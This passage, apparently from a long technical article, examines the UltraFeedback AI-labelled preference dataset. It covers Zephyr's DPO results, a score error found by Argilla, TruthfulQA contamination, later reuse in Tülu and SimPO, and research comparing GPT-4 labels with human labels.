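| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 billion | 7.34 | 90.60% |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7 billion | 6.84 | – |
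| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | 6.86 | 92.66% |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70 billion | 7.71 | – |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 7.94 | 89.37% |
| GPT-4 | – | 8.99 | 95.28% |

Much of Zephyr's strong performance came from its base model. Mistral's own chat version, Mistral-Instruct, had already nearly matched Llama 2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench. Zephyr was much weaker than the commercial models in mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues also warn that GPT-4, which judged both tests, favors models distilled from it.

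To measure what each stage contributed, the team trained Mistral 7B in several ways. The last row is the released model, and the AlpacaEval scores have standard errors:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval wins |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76% ± 1.63 |
| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% ± 1.23 |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top answers | 6.19 | 78.54% ± 1.44 |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% ± 1.22 |
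| SFT on UltraChat, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60% ± 1.03 |

DPO failed without SFT because the model had not learned the format of a conversation. In one example it answered the question and then kept printing the markers that separate the speakers' turns.

Adding one epoch of DPO raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.42 points, well within the standard error of either score. That result doesn't support Tunstall and colleagues' description of the gain as large on both benchmarks. The MT-Bench gain of 0.36 is more substantial, but that test has only 80 two-turn questions and the paper gives no standard errors for it. The evidence is better for three epochs, which the released model had. Its AlpacaEval score is almost five points above that of SFT alone, about three times the standard error of the difference.

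The model was overfitting after one epoch of DPO, when it ordered the training pairs almost perfectly, but further epochs still raised its scores on the chat tests. This only worked after a single epoch of SFT. With more SFT, longer DPO training made the model worse.

The third row of the table suggests that the comparison between answers matters more than the quality of the chosen ones. Training the model only to imitate UltraFeedback's best answers lowered its AlpacaEval score by seven points. Tunstall and colleagues understate this drop when they write that the step had no impact.

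### Bad answers with top scores

Soon afterwards, Argilla, a company that develops tools for inspecting and labelling data, found a fault in the pairs. Its staff sorted Zephyr's training data by the score of the chosen answer and found that some of the highest-scoring answers were plainly bad. GPT-4's written critiques of these answers were highly negative, but their overall scores were very high, usually 10. A processing error that turned 1s into 10s would explain this pattern. Argilla identified hundreds of such cases and narrowed the search to about 2,000 suspect examples. It reported the error to UltraFeedback's developers and the Zephyr team.

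The fault also showed that the Zephyr paper misdescribes its own data. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the answer with the highest mean score, which suggests the average of GPT-4's four ratings. The wrong 10s were in the overall score, which GPT-4 gave in a separate annotation, and they could only have decided the winners if the team had used that score. Four invented answers to one prompt show the difference:

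| Answer | Instruction-following | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty | Mean rating | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 10 (error) |
| D | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 6 |

The chosen answer is A by mean rating but C by overall score. C is the worst of the four, so any rejected answer would be better than it, and DPO would train the model in the wrong direction. Correcting C's score to 1 would fix this, but the two rules would still give different results, with B chosen by overall score and A by mean rating.

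Argilla switched to mean ratings, which changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The incorrect scores of 10 can explain only a small part of this, because even if each of the 2,000 suspect examples had decided a different prompt, they would account for about 3% of the dataset's 64,000 prompts. Most of the changes must come from ties and from ordinary disagreement between GPT-4's two annotations. About half of Zephyr's labels therefore depended on which of GPT-4's scores the developers used, though this doesn't mean those labels were wrong.

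Argilla trained Notus-7B with the new pairs and Zephyr's recipe. The model came out on 1 December 2023, according to the release notes on Ollama, a service for running open models. It scored higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval and a set of academic benchmarks and matched it on MT-Bench. Argilla's announcement also placed Notus above Anthropic's Claude 2 on AlpacaEval. The gain over Zephyr may still have been small, since Claude 2 was less than one point ahead of Zephyr in the Zephyr paper. DPO had evidently coped well with the faulty labels. Argilla left open whether mean ratings would still be better once the overall scores were corrected.

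### Test questions in the training data

Another problem is contamination, the presence of test questions in training data. UltraFeedback includes questions from TruthfulQA, and Tunstall and colleagues tested Zephyr on that benchmark. Cui and colleagues had checked for overlap with only three other test sets, and they advised users to check the dataset against their own tests. They included TruthfulQA partly because its reference answers make it easier for GPT-4 to judge honesty, so the labels probably contain information from those answers.

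Zephyr scored 57.44 on TruthfulQA, the highest of the 7B models in its paper, with Mistral-Instruct second at 56.28. A month later, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported the overlap between UltraFeedback and TruthfulQA. It left TruthfulQA out of comparisons involving models trained on UltraFeedback, including Zephyr and its own.

The Allen Institute, where most of that team worked, and Argilla both published versions of the pairs without the TruthfulQA questions. By then the contamination had already spread to other models. In a Hugging Face post, *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo asked the developers of one such model whether they had filtered out the questions and planned to retrain it on a clean version.

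Zephyr's score therefore doesn't fairly measure how it handles unfamiliar questions, and its 1.16-point lead over Mistral-Instruct means little. But contamination may not explain most of the score. The *Tulu 3* team removed the TruthfulQA questions from UltraFeedback and checked the remaining prompts for overlap with the team's tests. Preference training still raised the 8B model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 56.1.

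### Projects that reused the labels

Ivison and colleagues were also the first to show that Zephyr's recipe worked at a much larger scale. To make their Tülu 2 models, they trained Llama 2 with SFT on 326,154 examples from other sources, then with DPO on the binarized UltraFeedback labels for three epochs at Zephyr's learning rate. According to Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a post by a member of the team, the 70B run was their first at that size to converge, and its settings were copied from Zephyr. It took about seven days on a 512-core cluster of Google's TPU chips.

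| Tülu 2 model | AlpacaEval, before and after DPO | MT-Bench | TydiQA (multilingual) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% → 85.1% | 6.30 → 6.27 | 46.4 → 44.5 |
| 13B | 78.9% → 89.5% | 6.70 → 7.00 | 53.2 → 39.7 |
| 70B | 86.6% → 95.1% | 7.49 → 7.89 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

Scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding changed little, as they had when Cui and colleagues trained UltraLM with PPO. Scores on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, fell enough to lower the 70B model's average across seven tests from 73.8 to 72.1. Ivison and colleagues attributed the drop on TydiQA to training data that was mostly English. The 70B model's answers on AlpacaEval also became about 40% longer. In the same evaluation, with a fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge, Zephyr scored 86.3% on AlpacaEval, four points lower than the Zephyr paper reported.

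Researchers who compared training methods also adopted the Zephyr setup, because both datasets were public and the recipe was cheap to run. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the same binarized pairs and describes this training as distillation from stronger models rather than learning from human feedback. In a Stanford course project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira used DPO to train a model with only 0.5 billion parameters on the original UltraFeedback.

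Meng and colleagues used UltraChat-200k and the UltraFeedback labels to test SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Its reward is the average log probability per token, and the chosen answer has to win by a margin γ:

L(θ) = −log σ((β / |y_c|) log π_θ(y_c | x) − (β / |y_r|) log π_θ(y_r | x) − γ)

Here |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which uses AlpacaEval's prompts but compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and can adjust the score for length. With that adjustment, Mistral 7B won 8.4% of comparisons after SFT, 15.1% after DPO and 21.5% after SimPO.

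### New answers to the same prompts

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO for pairs of answers written by the reference model, but UltraFeedback's answers come from 17 other models. Zephyr therefore learned from good and bad answers that it might never have written, a limitation that better scoring can't fix.

In a second set of experiments, Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback's prompts but not its answers or GPT-4's ratings. They started from finished chat models, had each model write five new answers per prompt, and scored these with PairRM, an open ranking model. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Mistral-Instruct's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 26.8% with DPO and to 32.1% with SimPO. These gains don't prove that the new answers are better than the old ones, because the two sets of experiments started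 from different models.

*Tulu 3* compared the original UltraFeedback dataset with a version that kept the prompts but used newer models to generate the answers and labels. The new version gave better results after DPO. In a separate test, including answers from the model being trained also improved the average result.

### The method with newer models

The Tülu 3 team reused UltraFeedback's prompts and method. They removed the TruthfulQA prompts, and also the ShareGPT prompts because ShareGPT's users had never agreed to have their conversations used for training. The remaining 41,635 of the original 63,967 prompts supplied about 15% of the preference pairs for the 8B model and 12% for the 70B model.

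The team closely followed Cui and colleagues' procedure, but replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 in the pool of models, added stronger models, and used GPT-4o as the judge. To turn the ratings into training pairs, they used mean ratings, as Argilla had, and picked the rejected answer at random from those with a lower mean than the chosen answer, so the two could not tie.

The choice of judge made little difference. When five models, including two open ones, labelled the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, the DPO models trained on their labels averaged between 56.6 and 57.3 across the team's tests. The age of the answers seems to have mattered more. The team's final mixture beat the original UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B. The team suspects that the larger model gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers come from models weaker than the one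 being trained.

By then Zephyr's recipe had also failed to improve a stronger starting model. An early Tülu 3 model averaged 55.7 after SFT. DPO on the original UltraFeedback, with Zephyr's β, learning rate, batch size and three epochs, lowered the average to 55.2. A version of DPO that divides each log ratio by the answer's length, with a different β and only one epoch, raised it to 57.3. SimPO reached at most 52.9, but these tests cover knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as chat, and Meng and colleagues had focused on chat.

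Argilla built Cui and colleagues' rating procedure into distilabel, its software for generating training data, which made the method easier to repeat. Users can choose their own prompts, models and judge, and can request one overall rating instead of four to make fewer calls to the judge. Researchers also continued to train on the original dataset, as in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* in 2025, and Melikidze and colleagues adapted the method in 2026.

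## What GPT-4's labels measure, and the dispute over AI feedback

Cui and colleagues used AI feedback because money, time and annotators' knowledge limit how much preference data people can produce. A language model labels answers more cheaply, makes a dataset easier to expand, and should give better labels as models improve. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3, whose preference data began with 271,000 prompts, cost about $10,000. AI labels are only useful, however, if they match what people want from an answer.

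### How often GPT-4 agrees with people

To compare GPT-4's judgments with people's, Cui and colleagues drew 400 pairs of answers, 100 each from UltraFeedback and the AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat tests. Three undergraduate and graduate students independently marked each pair as a win, tie or loss. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time on average, and the students agreed with each other 56.1% of the time. GPT-4 matched the students' majority vote in 68.6% of cases. Picking one of the three outcomes at random would give 33%.

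That baseline is too low for most of the sample, because UltraLM-13B-PPO (UltraLM after PPO training) won most of its comparisons on the three tests. A majority of the students agreed on 266 pairs from these tests, and the published percentages imply that they preferred UltraLM's answer in 173 of them. A judge that always picked UltraLM would have matched the majority 65% of the time. GPT-4's 68.6% also covers the UltraFeedback pairs, where this strategy isn't available, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the agreement may only reflect how often UltraLM won.

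The same 266 pairs show how well an AI judge estimates a model's win rate:

| UltraLM-13B-PPO's wins on | People | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 78.5% | 83.9% | 95.1% |
| Evol-Instruct | 68.1% | 57.1% | 59.6% |
| UltraChat | 46.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Average | 64.3% | 67.3% | 76.1% |

GPT-4's win rates differ from the human ones by about ten points per test on average. They are too high on two tests and too low on the third, so the errors partly cancel out and GPT-4's overall average is only three points above the human figure. With 80 to 90 pairs per test, each win rate has a standard error of about five points, so chance may explain some of the difference. Claude, which the team added as a second AI judge, was even further from the human average.

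GPT-4 and the students also disagreed on reasoning tasks, where GPT-4 gave UltraLM fewer ties and more losses. The team asked an expert to work out the correct answers, and the results closely matched the students' judgments, so GPT-4 had probably underrated UltraLM on these tasks.

This study is better evidence about GPT-4 as a judge of models than about UltraFeedback's labels, because only a quarter of the pairs came from UltraFeedback and the published agreement rates combine all four sources.

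### Whose values the labels reflect

Binarization picks one winning answer for each prompt, so if one answer is more helpful and the other is safer, the label has to favor one quality. *Helpful or Safe?*, an ICML 2026 paper, re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs to see which quality the labels follow. Two general-purpose reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-8B and ArmoRM-8B, agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. A separate safety score from ArmoRM agreed with them only 45.2% of the time.

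The labels therefore reflect a general measure of answer quality that other reward models share, and this measure differs from ArmoRM's safety score. The difference is unsurprising, since safety was not one of the four qualities GPT-4 rated. The study calls its three scorers independent, but two of them come from ArmoRM. Skywork and the safety score were both trained on data other than UltraFeedback, so Skywork's agreement with the labels can't come from training on them.

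One safety scorer can't show that the labels favor unsafe answers. It agreed with the labels significantly less than half the time (p = 0.033), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to just under 50%, so its agreement was close to chance. Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include safety prompts, so most random pairs probably involve no conflict between helpfulness and safety. For a question about vitamins, a safety score may mostly reflect tone or length. A better test would use prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, several safety scorers and human judges.

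Training results also give little sign that UltraFeedback makes models less safe. For *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B separately on 14 preference datasets. UltraFeedback barely changed the model's safety score, from 91.8 to 91.9. Human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered it to 67.3 (2023 votes) and 58.1 (2024 votes). The team suggests that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers, so human labels can contain a value choice too.

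### Do the gains come from a stronger teacher?

Critics have also questioned why models improve after training on AI-generated data. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, but scores on tests of knowledge and coding barely changed or fell. Training on more ChatGPT data didn't improve the scores, but using a larger base model did.

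The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained a reinforcement learning method with an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. Training on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions brought a model close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question.

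UltraChat has about 14 times as many tokens as the largest dataset in that study, so the result may not fully apply to it. But UltraLM's uneven benchmark gains fit the same pattern. The study also shows that human raters without expert knowledge can miss errors in a confident answer.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned the value of the preference stage in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noted that GPT-3.5 generated popular SFT datasets, including UltraChat, while the stronger GPT-4 provided the preference labels. The apparent benefit of feedback might then come from switching to a better teacher model.

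They tested this with single-turn prompts from ShareGPT. In the feedback version, they first trained a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from this model, and they trained the model further on these choices with DPO. In the imitation version, they trained the base model on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

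For most base models, adding feedback after SFT on GPT-3.5's answers raised AlpacaEval scores by more than ten points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers alone matched or beat this result for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the initial SFT, feedback added little or nothing. The team found the same pattern when Claude replaced GPT-4.

One possible explanation is that preference learning can only reinforce good answers that appear in the pairs. If the student rarely writes good answers, it may learn more by copying a teacher's. Sharma and colleagues didn't extend their claim to human feedback, and they expected AI feedback to work better with accurate labels and a wider range of good answers.

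Zephyr has the mismatch they describe, but its results count against the teacher explanation. Imitating UltraFeedback's best answers lowered Zephyr's AlpacaEval score, while DPO on the same dataset raised it.

### Human and AI labels compared

The 14-dataset comparison by Ivison and colleagues tests more directly whether the choice of preference data matters. They trained the same model with DPO each time and averaged its scores over six categories of ability:

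| Preference data | Labels from | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, mean ratings | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |

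UltraFeedback ranked first, and contamination can't explain its lead. Without the truthfulness category (TruthfulQA), the model trained on UltraFeedback's mean ratings still averages 59.4, compared with 57.5 for HelpSteer and 56.9 for SFT alone.

This doesn't prove that GPT-4 is a better labeller than people, because most of the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. The two AlpacaFarm datasets are the closest match. GPT-4's labels led to a score 0.7 points higher, but that dataset had twice as many pairs, and both results were close to the starting score.

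How the labeller rates answers may matter more. HelpSteer's annotators rated several qualities of each answer separately, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, and HelpSteer nearly matched HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth of the pairs. Experiments with parts of UltraFeedback also suggested that separate ratings mattered more than the strength of the models that wrote the answers. But the model didn't learn many new facts from any of the datasets, since its factuality scores all stayed within a point of the starting score.

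### Learning from weak answers

Geng and colleagues found that preference learning can improve a model even when weaker models wrote both answers in each pair, which suggests that it does more than pass on a stronger teacher's ability. They kept only the UltraFeedback answers from models clearly weaker than Llama 3.2 3B and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. Imitating the chosen answers lowered its average score from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

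The proposed explanation, called the delta learning hypothesis, is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if it could already write a better answer than either. In one demonstration, a model used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two overshot, raising the average to 81.1, because the model had learned to add headings rather than to write three.

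The team also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple type of classifier. A student learns to prefer a better teacher's labels to a worse teacher's. In simplified notation, the main condition for improvement is:

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) − α_0 s > 0

Here α_0, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match a perfect classifier, with 1 being a perfect match. The term s measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors matches the student's errors. Suppose the student is at 0.8, the teachers are at 0.4 and 0.2, and s is 0. Then κ is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve even though both teachers are much worse than it is. In models with many dimensions, s is usually close to zero.

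To try this at full scale, the team replaced Tülu 3's preference data with answers from two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. They always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen, so they needed no judge. The Tülu 3 8B model averaged 57.2 after SFT, 63.0 with the original preference data and 63.4 with the new pairs. When GPT-4o relabelled the same pairs, it chose the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on its labels gave a slightly lower average of 62.9.

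This is strong evidence against the claim that the gains always require a stronger teacher. The model's SFT data already included answers from GPT-4o, yet preference training with much weaker models still added six points. But training Tülu to prefer the 72B Qwen model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, possibly because DPO also made good answers less likely when they were the rejected ones.

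Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a more general problem. If the same model always writes the chosen answer, the student can learn to recognize that model's style instead of its quality. Suppose the two models use some stylistic feature in shares p_c and p_r of their answers. The feature alone then identifies the chosen answer with accuracy:

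Accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 40%, guessing from bullet points alone would pick the chosen answer 70% of the time. With Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, the chosen answer was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and an LLM judge. Training on the judged dataset raised a small OLMo 2 model's average score by 4.8 points, while training on data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average. Mixing answers from nine models without a judge helped three of four student models but still did worse than the judged data.

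The two papers disagree about how well a single pair of models works, but they tested different students and different pairs, so the choice of models may explain the disagreement. The later result supports UltraFeedback's use of 17 models.

Developers can combine the two methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute, describes running DPO on "high-contrast paired data" after SFT and before reinforcement learning. According to Curci and colleagues, Olmo 3's developers found that delta pairs and LLM-judged pairs complemented each other.

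### When the labeller is also the judge

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and judged the models trained on it. If GPT-4 rewards a trait in both roles, models that learn the trait score higher, whether or not people like it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models can favor answers for their length, style or position in the prompt. Of these, length is the easiest for a model to learn to exploit, which is why AlpacaEval 2 can adjust for it.

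Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a less visible bias, in which a judge favors students trained on data from itself or a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team trained a separate student on each set of answers, and the three teachers then judged the students against each other. For teachers i and j, the leakage score is:

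PLS = ½ [(W_ii − A_ij) / A_ij + (W_jj − A_ji) / A_ji]

W_ij is the win rate that judge j gives to teacher i's student, and A_ij is the average of W_ii and W_ij. If each student had a win rate of 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other judge, the score would be 20%.

With Mistral 7B students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The last result doesn't rule out bias, because the measure only detects differences between two judges and would miss a preference that GPT-4o and Llama share.

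The bias was much smaller when the teachers only labelled pairs. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with SFT and 5.2% with DPO. UltraFeedback's labels may therefore distort GPT-4's judgments less than training on GPT-4's own answers would. The result also weakens Sharma and colleagues' case. They used the same model as teacher and judge and thought this favored feedback, but it may have favored imitation more.

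The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified the right student 82.4% of the time. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test against human labels, telling a judge to avoid the bias didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a held-out set of examples cut the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

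Tests without an LLM judge avoid this problem. UltraFeedback's lead in the comparison of 14 datasets is more convincing because only two of the 11 benchmarks came from AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge.

### HelpSteer2 and the cost of human labels

For the *HelpSteer2* dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia used human ratings instead of GPT-4's. They hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States through the company Scale AI, and at least three people rated each answer on five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of all annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

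Annotators' agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. It rose partly because the guidelines became clearer and partly because the team removed ratings and answers on which people disagreed. The final figure therefore describes the selected data, not how often people agree in general. The dataset also excludes code and languages other than English because the annotators weren't qualified to judge them. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 because of these limits of cost and knowledge.

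The helpfulness ratings depended little on an answer's length (correlation 0.08). On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, a 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, and ArmoRM, an 8B model trained with GPT-4-generated data, scored 90.8%. The HelpSteer2 model did better on the hardest chat comparisons, 80.3% to 76.8%. Neither source of labels was clearly better, and the models also differed in size and training method.

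UltraFeedback infers preferences from ratings, and two studies help to test that method. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings disagreed in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct comparisons of the two answers in HelpSteer2 and found a much better match, with a correlation of 0.90 between averaged ratings and preferences. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so ratings can miss small differences even when they generally agree with preferences.

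### Terms of use

Wang and colleagues, who developed HelpSteer2, also had a legal reason to avoid GPT-4's labels. They write that model providers' terms prohibit using outputs to develop competing models. They name UltraFeedback among the datasets affected and warn of legal risks for companies that train on them. Alpaca's developers had already cited this restriction. For HelpSteer2, the team kept only the users' messages from ShareGPT and removed ChatGPT's replies.

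*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) lists UltraFeedback under the permissive MIT License. That license covers only the rights the dataset's publishers can grant, and it doesn't cancel any terms they accepted when they used GPT-4. Some organizations keep such data out of their products. Sharma and colleagues note that Toyota Research Institute, where several of them worked, used the OpenAI and Anthropic data only for scientific evaluation and uses none internally.
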